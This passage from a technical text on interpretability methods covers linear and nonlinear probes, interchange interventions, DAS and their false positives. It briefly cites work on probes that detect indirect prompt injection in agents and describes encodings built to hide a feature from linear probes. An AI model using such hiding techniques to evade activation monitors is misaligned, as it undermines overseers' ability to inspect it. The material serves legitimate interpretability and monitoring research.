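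Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the states reduces our uncertainty about the variable $V$. This follows from the data-processing inequality, which says that processing data can't add information to it. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, used the same inequality to conclude that BERT's vectors for a sentence contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself.

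What later layers can add is easier access. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, compare this to decrypting a document. The encrypted and decrypted versions contain the same information about the document's topic, but the decrypted one is far more useful. They measure usable information relative to a family $\mathcal{F}$ of probes, such as all linear ones:

$$I_{\mathcal{F}}(R \to V) = H_{\mathcal{F}}(V) - H_{\mathcal{F}}(V \mid R)$$

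The last term is the lowest average loss that any probe in the family can achieve with the state $R$ as input, and the term before it is the lowest average loss without it. Computation inside the network can increase the difference between these two terms, although it can't increase mutual information.

The earlier example with two numbers shows how this makes a joined-layer probe misleading. Each of $z_1$ and $z_2$ is +1 or −1, and the variable is their product $c$. Suppose layer 5 holds both numbers, and layer 6 erases them and keeps only $r$, which equals $z_1 + z_2$ if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise.

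| $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $r$ | $c$ | $2r - z_1 - z_2 - 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |

A linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right at either layer alone, but it gets all four on the joined layers, using the formula in the last column. Layer 5 already determines $c$ completely, and layer 6 supplies a nonlinear feature that the linear probe can't compute, so the gain doesn't show that the network stored half of $c$ at each layer. A nonlinear probe at layer 5 would get all four cases right, revealing that layer 5 is sufficient. That comparison is needed before interpreting a joined-layer probe's gain.

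Conditional probing measures how much a layer's state adds to what a probe can read from a baseline. Hewitt and colleagues train one probe on the baseline joined with the layer's state and another on the baseline joined with zeros, then subtract the second score from the first. In RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, ordinary probing suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. Using the input embeddings as the baseline, they found that only the part already available in those embeddings fades. With an earlier layer as the baseline, the same subtraction would measure how much a later layer adds to what a linear probe can read, but it wouldn't show whether the later layer contains new information or makes existing information easier to read.

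### Probes at a single token position

The information argument does not hold in practice for most probes, because they read only one token position. Attention brings in information from other positions, so the vector at a later layer depends on more than the earlier vector at the same position. If every addition problem ends in an equals sign, the embedding at that position is the same for all of them and contains no information about the carry. A few layers later, the vector there may determine the carry completely.

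Pimentel and colleagues argue that a single token's vector determines the whole sentence, because two different sentences will almost never produce the same vector. This assumes unlimited numerical precision and a perfect probe. An actual probe trained on a few thousand examples can still gain information from a second layer.

Even a real gain from joining layers doesn't show that the carry is distributed across them. Suppose attention brings one units digit to the final position at layer 10, the network uses and erases it, and attention brings the other digit at layer 14. A joined-layer probe could work out the carry from both digits, although the network never had both at that position at the same time. To test whether the gain comes from information at other positions, we can give a nonlinear probe all the positions of the earliest layer in the set. If it matches the joined-layer probe,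 the later layers weren't necessary.

In practice, training a probe on several layers together doesn't always help. In *How Much is Left?* (2026), which predicts how many more tokens a language model will write, a linear probe on all layers had a smaller error than any single-layer probe. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) tests whether probes can tell that a model has read a planted malicious instruction. Joining three adjacent layers lowered the average AUROC from 0.964 to 0.956. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes on all layers performed about as well as a good single-layer probe, while nonlinear probes did worse on all layers than on one.

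A probe trained on several layers joined together has more weights to fit with the same examples than a single-layer probe, so it can overfit even though its input contains at least as much information. So if it does no better than the single-layer probe, that is weak evidence that the information isn't distributed across layers.

### Floors and controls for probe scores

Probe scores need a floor and a ceiling just as IIA does. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, sets the floor at the best score that some chosen simple inputs allow and the ceiling at the best score that the full input allows, then rescales the probe's score between them. In one experiment, small transformers combined the results of simulated studies. When the type of data changed, the probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the rescaled score rose from 0.78 to 0.82. The lower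 $R^2$ therefore did not show that the representation was worse. Garg also calculated floors for four well-known claims about language models, including the Othello result, and found that the input text alone largely explained some of them.

Suppose a position contains only one of the two units digits. If that digit is 0, the carry is always 0, and if it is 9, the carry is 1 nine times in ten. Guessing the more likely carry for each digit is right 75% of the time, so a probe that predicts the carry with 75% accuracy at that position may be using only that digit.

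A second control tests how much the probe can memorise. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to read parts of speech from the 2018 language model ELMo. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same probes to predict it, which requires recognising each word and memorising its label. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random labels.

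| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 21 on the random one. Dropout, a common way to limit overfitting, didn't help, but shrinking the hidden layer did. For the carry, we could give each of the 100 pairs of units digits a random label of 0 or 1. If the nonlinear probe learns these labels nearly as well as it learns the carry, its advantage over the linear probe is weak evidence about the encoding.

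A probe's accuracy on random labels depends on both the probe and how easily the model's states reveal which word is present. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that this accuracy dropped substantially when the probes read a model with random weights. An untrained network is therefore a separate control. When Hewitt and Liang put untrained layers above ELMo's trained word embeddings, a linear probe still predicted parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, less than a percentage point below its accuracy on the trained network. Most words have a usual part of speech, so the embeddings already contain most of the information the probe needs.

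The test inputs also have to be ones whose labels the probe could not have memorised in training. Jiang assigns each sequence entirely to training or testing. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), which trains linear probes for carries and result digits at every layer, also uses separate test sets. In arithmetic, testing on new problems may not be enough, because there are only 100 pairs of units digits. A random split of two-digit problems puts nearly all of these pairs in both sets, so a nonlinear probe could memorise the carry for each pair. It is safer to leave some pairs, such as 7 and 5, out of training entirely.

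### The argument over probe size

Researchers have disagreed about how powerful a probe should be. Hewitt and Liang recommended selective probes, which usually meant linear ones, but they accepted nonlinear probes for a harder sentence-structure task, where these were more accurate. Pimentel and colleagues replied in 2020 that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train. If the goal is to estimate how much information a state contains, every probe gives a lower bound, and a more accurate probe gives a tighter one. They saw no difference between a probe learning the task and a state encoding the answer. They also objected that random labels penalise memorisation, which is part of knowing a language.

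By their own reasoning, though, a perfect probe would measure only the information in the input sentence, and they admitted that we would learn nothing about the network from this. They suggested studying how easily a probe can extract information instead. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argued for considering accuracy and complexity together, because researchers can game either one alone. A year later, Hewitt and colleagues proposed treating the choice of probe family as a hypothesis about the form in which a network makes a variable available.

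That last approach suits a flat IIA best. A sufficiently powerful probe could compute the carry from the digits in the input embeddings, so its success at every layer would not be evidence for any encoding. How much a small amount of nonlinearity helps, and at which layers, is more informative. Reporting the gain for several hidden layer sizes also makes it harder to pick the size that supports a favourite explanation.

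### Refitting a probe after removing its direction

People sometimes test whether a network uses what a probe reads by removing the probe's direction $w$, a vector of length 1, from the hidden state:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w$$

Researchers conclude that the network depended on the variable if its accuracy drops, and that it didn't if its accuracy stays the same. Jiang shows that neither conclusion follows, because the variable is usually still present in the network.

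The experiments used three tasks in which the answer changes as the network reads: whether the number of ones so far is odd, the combined effect of a series of permutations of three objects, and the nesting depth of brackets. Jiang trained five types of four-layer network on them, including transformers and Mamba, an architecture that updates a running state as it reads. Each type had 128 coordinates per position and was trained with four random seeds. Jiang also fine-tuned larger pretrained models.

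First, Jiang compared linear probes with nonlinear ones at the layers where the variable becomes readable:

| Task and network | Layer | Linear | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even, Mamba | Fourth | 99.79% | 99.96% |
| Odd or even, transformer | Fourth | 99.93% | 99.95% |
| Bracket depth, Mamba | Second | 99.94% | 100.00% |
| Bracket depth, transformer | First | 99.21% | 99.96% |

At the chosen layers, the largest gap between the linear and nonlinear probes is 0.75 points, and Jiang takes this as a sign that the linear probes weren't missing much nonlinear structure. But the gap is small partly because of which layers were chosen, since a nonlinear probe can gain at most 0.79 points where a linear probe already scores 99.21%. At Mamba's first layer on the bracket task, the gap was about 6 points. Jiang suggests that the encoding is partly nonlinear there and that deeper layers make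 it linear, though the nonlinear probe may have done some of the counting itself.

Jiang then removed the linear probe's direction and trained a new probe on what remained. On the bracket task, the new probe for the transformer's first layer scored 1.000, the same as the old one. On the odd-or-even task, the score for Mamba's fourth layer went from 0.987 to 0.988. The scores didn't drop because the information is encoded redundantly. Suppose the state is $h = (y, y)$ and the probe uses the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read $y$ from the second. Whether the network's accuracy drops depends on which coordinate the network was using.

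If a swap copies only the probe's coordinate from the source and the network uses the other copy, the output won't change. We might then blame distribution across layers, although both copies are at the same layer. This mistake is less likely with DAS, which trains the rotation on the network's output rather than on a probe's accuracy.

Jiang ran a better test by removing one direction after another, training a new probe each time, until no linear probe beat chance or 100 directions were gone. In the odd-or-even and permutation tasks, removing a single direction had lowered the small networks' above-chance accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole set lowered it by 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and network, while removing equally many random directions lowered it by at most 3.9%. The networks therefore depended heavily on directions that had looked irrelevant when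 only one was removed.

In one run of Mamba on the odd-or-even task, by contrast, removing 23 directions at the fourth layer brought a new linear probe down to 0.514 (chance is 0.5), yet the network still did the task. A nonlinear code might have survived, since the method removes only what linear probes can read. But the fourth layer is the network's last, and little besides the output layer follows it to read such a code, so it is also plausible that the new probe was not trained properly.

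Probe scores are also a poor guide to where to intervene. In a fine-tuned 12-layer transformer, the probe for bracket depth was most accurate in the last layer (98.8%), but removing the probe's direction did the most damage four layers earlier. An experimenter who ran swaps only at the layer with the highest probe accuracy could miss the layers where the network is most sensitive.

### A network with a known nonlinear feature

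BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* provides a network built to encode one feature nonlinearly. BlueDot trained it to detect eight yes-or-no features of a short text, such as whether it mentions a food or a country. A frozen sentence encoder turns the text into 384 numbers, and a small five-layer network predicts the features from them. At the second hidden layer, which has 64 coordinates, a linear probe read seven of the features with 97% to 100% accuracy. Its accuracy for "country" was only about 45%, although the complete network detects countries with 96% accuracy. A nonlinear probe at the same layer also reached about 96% for "country", which is the large nonlinear gain that the three-probe design is meant to detect.

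The solvers described the encoding in different ways. One found a plane in which texts that mention a country lie near the centre and the others lie further out, so distance from the centre indicates whether a text mentions a country. Another described the encoding as a product of features. Multiplying a text's position along one axis by +1 if it mentions food and −1 if it doesn't raised the linear probe's accuracy from 43% to 93%. A third found that the squared position along the food axis alone predicted country mentions with an AUROC of 0.976.

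These descriptions largely agree. Food determines which side of zero a text falls on, and country determines how far from zero it is. Multiplying the position by its sign gives that distance, and squaring the position gives the distance squared. The food and country labels are independent, so the network isn't deriving country from food.

The solver who found the plane also tested whether the network uses it. Moving texts without a country towards the centre changed the network's answer about country 82% of the time, and moving texts with a country outwards changed it 99% of the time. Each edit changed the other seven answers in only about 1% of cases.

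The nonlinear encoding in the puzzle lasts for only one layer, so it doesn't explain a flat sweep. Linear probes decode country with 99% accuracy at the layer before and 96% at the layer after. But the puzzle is a clean example of the problem with joining layers. The network has no token positions and no residual stream, so each layer depends only on the one before. If we joined the nonlinear layer to the next one, a linear probe's accuracy could rise from 45% to about 96% using only the next layer. We would be wrong to conclude that country is distributed, and comparing the joined probe with the best single-layer probe would prevent that mistake.

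Entrants to the puzzle were also asked to train a network with an even stranger encoding. One entrant tried to hide sentiment in the change between two layers, $v = h_3 - h_2$. In two reserved coordinates of $v$, texts with the sentiment feature lay around a circle and the others lay near its centre. Both groups had the same average, so a linear probe on those coordinates scored 0.32, no better than guessing, but distance from the centre separated them well.

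The encoding was hidden only in those two coordinates. A linear probe could still read sentiment from the full 64-coordinate change, and from each layer separately. In principle, a powerful enough probe could also read anything in the change from $h_2$ alone, because the network computes $h_3$ from $h_2$, which makes the change a function of $h_2$.

### Readable but unused

None of these probes can show what the network uses. For example, a probe identified the task from one language model's hidden states with 100% accuracy, but swaps at the same positions had no effect. Tehenan and colleagues added interventions to their probing study for this reason.

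*can we teach a model to encode a semantic feature on a...*, another entry in the puzzle, measured the difference directly. It reserved three coordinates of a hidden layer and trained the network to place each text on one of two nested spheres there, with texts that mention a country on the inner one. A probe that used only the distance from the centre had an AUROC of 0.9998, but moving texts from the outer sphere to the inner one raised the network's score for country by only 0.019. The later layers were getting country from the other 61 coordinates, where it was also easy to read.

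The author then trained the network further, so that its later layers would respond to the spheres. The same edit now changed the score by 3.08, more than 160 times as much as before. The probe's AUROC was 0.9997, almost the same as when the network ignored the spheres.

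## Linear subspace tests and their false positives

Only an intervention can show whether a network uses a variable, so we have to return to interchange interventions after probing. One DAS score at one site is weak evidence, because the intervention size may have been wrong. Repeating the search at many sizes gives a curve whose shape can distinguish between causes that produce the same low score at a single size.

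### From one coordinate to the whole vector

We fix the site and the input pairs, train DAS separately at sizes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the full width $d$, and plot IIA on held-out pairs. The last point needs no training. When $k = d$, nothing of the base vector survives, and the DAS formula reduces to

$$h' = R^{\top}R\,h_s = h_s$$

Every rotation then gives the same result, a copy of the source's whole vector.

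The curve is easier to read if we leave out pairs where the causal model predicts the base's answer, because a swap that has no effect then scores 0. We can then plot one curve for pairs where the causal model predicts the source's answer and another for pairs where it predicts a third answer, as when 17 + 25 should become 32 rather than 42 (the base's answer) or 77 (the source's).

| How the site holds the variable | Small swap, either group | Whole vector, source's answer predicted | Whole vector, third answer predicted |
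|---|---|---|---|
| In a small subspace of its own | High | High | Low if the site holds other variables too |
| Mixed with other variables | Low | High | Low |
| Not at all, or with copies elsewhere | Low | Low | Low |

An early rise in both groups suggests a small linear code. If the first group rises only near full size, the information is there but no small subspace carries it alone. Suppose a site holds eight numbers, each +1 or −1, and the network outputs their product. If the products differ in the two runs, copying any seven of the eight numbers works half the time, no better than guessing, while copying all eight always works. A late rise can also come from a large linear code, or from a search that failed at the smaller sizes.

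If the curve never rises, nonlinearity is a poor explanation. Copying the whole vector also copies any nonlinear code at that site, so if the network reads such a code from there, the answer should change. More likely, the site is wrong, copies of the variable elsewhere outweigh this one, or the variable doesn't exist. Two parts of the vector could also cancel each other out.

### The whole-vector baseline on multiple-choice questions

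The MIB benchmark shows how much a whole-vector score depends on the pairs. In one of its tasks, the model reads that a box is brown and has to pick the box's colour from four options labelled A to D, answering with the letter. Mueller and colleagues hypothesise that the model first works out the position of the correct option, from 1 to 4, then looks up the letter at that position.

Suppose the right option in the base is the fourth, so the answer is D. MIB uses three kinds of source, and they test different things:

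| What differs in the source | Source's answer | Output if nothing transfers | Output if the position transfers | Output if the letter transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right option is now second | B | D | B | B |
| The labels are now E to H | H | D | D | H |
| Both | F | D | B | F |

Only the pairs in the bottom row separate all three outcomes. With equal numbers of each kind of pair, a swap that copies the source's whole answer scores 1 if we are testing the letter and 1/3 if we are testing the position. A swap that does nothing scores 0 on the letter test and 1/3 on the position test.

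The benchmark averages over the three kinds of pair. These are its scores in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| Model | Letter, whole vector | Letter, DAS | Position, whole vector | Position, DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 61 (100) | 95 (97) | 44 (77) | 77 (93) |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 77 (100) | 94 (100) | 46 (68) | 77 (91) |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 35 (99) | 86 (95) | 49 (99) | 78 (100) |

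The scores of 99% and 100% for the letter are not evidence for the two-step algorithm. Copying the whole vector at the last layer of the final token always gives the source's answer, so any causal model that solves the task would pass. The averages of 35% to 77% are more informative, because they show that whole-vector swaps often fail elsewhere. Mueller and colleagues attribute these failures to other sites mixing the letter with information about order and position. DAS keeps its average at 86% or more, so it can apparently separate the letter from that information at most layers.

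Qwen's 99% for the position is more surprising, since copying a whole answer would score about 33%. At that layer, the vector presumably encodes the position but not yet the letter, which later layers look up in the base input's list. Swapping the whole vector can therefore isolate a variable if the site holds no other information that affects the answer.

In another MIB task, the prompts ask for a city's country, continent or language. Half of them ask about the swapped attribute, and half ask about a different one, whose answer should stay the same. Swapping the whole vector copies everything about the city, so it fails on the second half. It averages 45% to 53%, compared with 57% to 75% for DAS.

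A linear test can also give a false positive when the paired inputs are too similar. In the earlier example with two numbers, the variable was the product $z_1z_2$, which no linear swap could transfer reliably. But if the two inputs in each pair have the same $z_2$, copying $z_1$ transfers the product every time, and the nonlinear code passes the test. To prevent this, the rest of the input, here $z_2$, has to vary within pairs too.

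### Random subspaces and learned sizes

A high score at a large size may need no learning at all. Let $w$ be the gradient of the model's preference between two answers with respect to the hidden vector, and let $\Delta = h_s - h_b$. For small changes, copying the whole vector shifts the preference by $w^{\top}\Delta$. Copying a random subspace of $k$ dimensions, with projection $P$, shifts it on average by

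$$\mathbb{E}\left[w^{\top}P\Delta\right] = \frac{k}{d}\,w^{\top}\Delta$$

Swapping a random subspace of 16 out of 4,096 dimensions produces, on average, 0.4% of the full effect, and swapping one of 2,137 dimensions produces 52%. If a whole-vector swap would move the preference from +2 to −2, a random subspace of the larger size would move it to about −0.09 on average, enough to change perhaps half of the answers. A subspace that large therefore has to outperform random subspaces of the same size, not just a swap that does nothing.

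Small random subspaces have the opposite problem of barely changing the state, which makes them a weak control. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) uses a stronger one, a random subspace orthogonal to the learned one, with the change rescaled to the same length. This tests whether the direction of the change matters or whether any change of that length would have the same effect. An orthogonal subspace of equal dimension doesn't exist if the learned subspace takes up more than half of the dimensions.

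Random controls can also show that a subspace was poorly chosen. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) removed subspaces of 2 to 64 dimensions from a 64-dimensional state. For the smaller subspaces, removing the directions a probe found did less damage than removing random directions.

Standard DAS needs a separate search at every size. Wu and colleagues avoided this with Boundless DAS, which learns the size together with the rotation. It replaces the sharp choice between copied and uncopied coordinates with a soft boundary $b$. For a single variable, coordinate $i$ gets the weight

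$$m_i = \sigma\left(\frac{b-i}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The new coordinate is a mixture, with a share $m_i$ from the source and $1-m_i$ from the base. If $b = 10$ and $\beta = 2$, the eighth coordinate is 73% source and the twelfth 27%. Because the mixture changes smoothly with $b$, gradient descent can move the boundary. During training $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, and every coordinate ends up either copied or not. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses similar masks to avoid a manual search.

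The learned size is one point on the curve and may not be the smallest that works. In Dalton's carry experiment, Boundless DAS selected 52.2% and 51.3% of the dimensions in the two models. Those swaps rarely worked, so these sizes don't show that the carry occupies half of the residual stream. A search that started near half and learned little would also end there.

### A direction through a dormant pathway

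If interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) rises when a researcher tries a new site or size after a flat sweep, the researcher may have found the variable, or may have found a way to produce the right answer that the network itself never uses.

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, give a tiny example. A network receives a number $x$, computes three hidden units $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs the third unit plus twice the second (we have flipped one sign for convenience). The output always equals $x$. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect, and the second could affect the output but is always zero. With a base of 1 and a source of 5:

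| What we copy | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction halfway between the first two | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last swap gives a perfect result without changing the third unit, which alone determines the output in an ordinary run. The two runs differ along the halfway direction because their first units differ. Moving the base along that direction changes the first and second units equally, so the second unit becomes 2, a value that no input produces. Makelov and colleagues call the second unit's direction dormant and the first unit's direction disconnected.

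Increasing the intervention size doesn't necessarily reveal the problem. Copying both units removes the effect, but DAS can preserve it by combining the halfway direction with others that hardly differ between the runs.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. The task was again to complete a sentence about Mary and John with the name that appears only once. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which position the repeated name had, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to pick the other name. The source reversed the order of the two names, so transferring the signal should make the model choose the wrong one. The researchers trained one direction in the hidden units of the layer-8 MLP, which seems to play little part in the task, and one in the residual stream after that layer. They then repeated each swap without the part of the direction that later computation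 ignores:

| Vector at the final token | What they copied | Loss of preference for the right name | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP hidden units | Whole vector | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP hidden units | Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP hidden units | Direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream | Whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream | Learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
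| Residual stream | Direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying the whole MLP vector slightly strengthened the preference for the right answer, but copying only one direction within it removed nearly half of that preference. Most of this effect vanished when the ignored part of the direction was removed. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect under the same test. In ordinary runs, the heads that signal position were also the only components that wrote a different amount along the residual-stream direction depending on the order of the names. These results are much better evidence that the network uses that direction.

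Makelov and colleagues also trained a direction on an MLP with random weights, and added only the change caused by the swap to the real MLP's output. This direction had an even stronger effect than the original, so the result depended on the MLP's position between two groups of heads rather than on anything the MLP had learned. They expect such directions to be common because an MLP's hidden layer is usually four times as wide as the residual stream, which leaves many directions that don't affect its output, and because the MLP can usually write in any direction that later layers read.

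Tanyel and Ayvaz prove more generally that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of a vector add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole when the rest has an opposing effect. If the learned MLP direction contributes 46.7% and the total is −8%, the rest of the vector must contribute about −55%. On CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, the median DAS score is two to three times the whole-vector score. The accepted residual-stream direction also has a larger effect than its whole vector, so a larger effect alone doesn't prove that a swap used a dormant pathway.

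### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and other developers of DAS answered in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. (Geiger is also an author of the published version of the paper they were answering.) Their best argument uses the tiny network. Everyone agrees that the third unit is the right thing to swap there. But the output ignores some combinations of the second and third units, and the third unit's direction partly overlaps with these:

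$$(0,0,1) = (0,-0.4,\,0.8) + (0,\,0.4,\,0.2)$$

The first vector on the right has no effect on the output, since $2(-0.4) + 0.8 = 0$. If we remove it and swap along what remains, the output moves from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. The correct direction therefore keeps 20% of its effect and fails the same test as the MLP direction.

More generally, they argue that a network's states vary in whatever directions its inputs cause, and nothing forces this variation to avoid directions that don't affect the next layer. A faithful direction can therefore have a part that doesn't affect the next layer. They also argue that linear algebra has no preferred axes, so the halfway direction would look like an ordinary way of carrying $x$ if we chose it as an axis. They regard it as a real fact about the network's causal structure rather than an illusion.

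Wu, Geiger and their co-authors also question the evidence. They would count an IIA of 4.2% as a failed search, since GPT-2 gets about 92% of the examples right. Makelov and colleagues also trained directions that made a larger model recall one fact in place of another, but they trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Such a direction may only mean "give the source's answer" and may not work on other facts.

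The two sides agree on the algebra and on the main GPT-2 measurements. They disagree about whether a swap explains a network's normal computation if it works by giving a component a role it doesn't have in ordinary runs. In practice, the answer depends on what the swap is meant to show. Swapping along the MLP direction shows that later layers would respond to a position signal from that MLP, but swapping the whole vector gives no sign that the MLP normally sends one. The reply establishes that we shouldn't reject a direction only because it has an ignored part.

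The objection about IIA also creates a problem for anyone studying a chance-level result. Graded scores can reveal partial effects that IIA misses, but here a graded score made a doubtful direction look important. A new partial effect therefore needs to be checked with a whole-vector comparison, fresh inputs, and a version of the component with random weights.

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) chooses subspaces that are nearly independent of one another instead of those with the largest effect. In the tiny network, the halfway direction and the rest of the state both reveal $x$, so this method would not separate them.

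### Planted pathways

In a real network we rarely know which pathway a swap used. Liu and Chen (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026) solved this by planting artificial pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways did nothing on any test prompt, but an intervention could activate them by pushing the state outside its usual range. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to see which swaps had depended on them.

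On a task where the model chooses "he" or "she", three of the four kinds of pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. When DAS trained with these planted pathways present, they supplied more than half of the decision in 81% to 100% of its successes. This shows that DAS will use such a pathway if it exists, but not that ordinary models contain many. Liu and Chen had also designed half of the pathways to push towards the expected answer.

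Measuring how far the swapped state lay from natural states didn't identify the successes that depended on a planted pathway, which on this task tended to be closer to natural states than the others. Liu and Chen got better results from a test further downstream, in which they limited each later MLP neuron to the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. This separated the two kinds of success with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00. In the three larger models, the AUROC was only 0.39 to 0.70 when every neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was unusual.

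In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, DAS still found swaps that worked when Liu and Chen barred it from the subspace that carried the variable, but about 30% of its successes on subject-verb agreement depended on such neurons.

### States outside the network's normal range

A swap combines parts of two states into one that the network may never produce itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1, and we copy the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1). The result, (1, 1), is 1.41 from the centre, outside the disc. They prove that the only convex shape that always avoids this is a box aligned with the swapped coordinates.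 They also tested three common methods on language models, including Boundless DAS on Alpaca, and found that each produced states further from the natural ones than a baseline of natural states was.

Many of these departures are harmless. If later layers read only the sign of a coordinate, replacing 3 with 0.2 makes no difference, even if 0.2 never occurs alongside the base's other values. Others change the answer by a route that ordinary inputs don't use. In one example by Grant and colleagues, a network decides by the sign of

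$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4$$

On every ordinary input $h_1 = h_2$, so these two cancel and the last two coordinates decide. The base is (1, 1, 1, 1) and the source is (3, 3, −1, −1). We can extend their example to show errors in both directions:

| Coordinates copied | State after the swap | $y$ | Same sign as the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third and fourth | (1, 1, −1, −1) | −1 | Yes |
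| Second | (1, 3, 1, 1) | −1 | Yes |
| First, third and fourth | (3, 1, −1, −1) | 1 | No |

The second row is their false positive, where the swap works only because it breaks the balance between $h_1$ and $h_2$. The bottom row is a false null, where the swap includes both coordinates that matter but also one that the network normally cancels, and the resulting imbalance hides the effect. Grant and colleagues think exact balances like this are unlikely in real networks, but a partial imbalance could still weaken a correct swap enough to leave the answer unchanged.

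A departure can also go unnoticed until the context changes. In another of their examples, a swap correctly produces class A while a context value stays below 0.75. Above 0.75, the model outputs an unrelated class C, although ordinary states produce C only once the value reaches 1. If most test inputs had values between 0.75 and 1, IIA would be low even though the same swap works outside that range. Wrong answers that don't match the base, the source or the prediction would be a warning sign.

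To keep swapped states closer to natural ones, Grant and colleagues add a second term to the DAS training loss. For each swap, they find ordinary inputs with the combination of values that the swap should create, average their hidden states, and penalise the distance from this average:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{DAS}} + \varepsilon\,L_{\mathrm{distance}}$$

In the Alpaca experiment, small values of $\varepsilon$ reduced the departure without lowering IIA. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training on a modified distance term alone cut the departure from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 0.99. The resulting rotations also worked better on a new arrangement of classes. The penalty doesn't distinguish harmless departures from harmful ones. Both experiments began with high IIA, so we can't infer from them how often departures cause a flat result.

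A researcher with a chance-level result could retrain DAS with this penalty. Higher accuracy on held-out pairs would suggest that unnatural states were partly responsible for the original result. But the method needs ordinary inputs with the right combination of values. If a site holds only the carry and the last digit of the answer, changing 17 + 25 to have no carry should give a state like that of 11 + 21, which also ends in 2. If the site holds the units digits themselves, no ordinary input has the right combination, because 7 and 5 always produce a carry. A swap that changes only the carry must then create a contradictory state, and we can't use the causal model to predict how the network will respond to it.

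## Swapping through a nonlinear map

The most direct test for a nonlinear encoding keeps every step of DAS except the rotation. In its place we put a function that can bend the space of hidden states as well as turn it, as long as we can undo it exactly. With $\phi$ for this alignment map, the vector we put into the base run is

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\left[(I - P_k)\,\phi(h_b) + P_k\,\phi(h_s)\right]$$

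If $\phi$ is a rotation, swapping through it is ordinary DAS. If linear swaps fail at a site and swaps through a nonlinear $\phi$ succeed, this suggests a nonlinear encoding but doesn't establish one, because a flexible enough map can produce the same result in a network that never computes the variable, and even in one that can't do the task.

### Reversible networks

Most neural networks discard information, so we can't run them backwards. Sutter and colleagues used a reversible residual network, or RevNet, which avoids this problem by design. Each of its layers splits a vector into two halves, $a$ and $b$, and shifts each half by an amount that depends on the other:

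$$a' = a + F(b) \qquad b' = b + G(a')$$

We undo the layer by subtracting $G(a')$ from $b'$ to recover $b$, then subtracting $F(b)$ from $a'$ to recover $a$. $F$ and $G$ are small ordinary networks and don't have to be invertible themselves. Sutter and colleagues made the map more complex by adding layers or widening these inner networks.

The earlier example with two numbers shows how such shifts can isolate a nonlinear concept. The site holds $z_1$ and $z_2$, each +1 or −1, and we want to swap their product $c$ without changing $z_2$. Two layers are enough, which gives four shifts. None of them moves the state (1, 1), where $c$ is already +1. The other three states move like this:

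| $c$ | Original state | First coordinate shifted | Second shifted | First shifted | Second shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 4) | (−1, 4) | (−1, 1) |
| −1 | (1, −1) | (5, −1) | (5, 2) | (−1, 2) | (−1, −1) |
| +1 | (−1, −1) | (3, −1) | (3, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |

The first shift, for example, adds 4 to the first coordinate whenever the second is −1. After the last shift, the first coordinate equals $c$ and the second equals $z_2$, so copying the first coordinate from another run changes only $c$. Subtracting the shifts in reverse order then gives one of the four original states.

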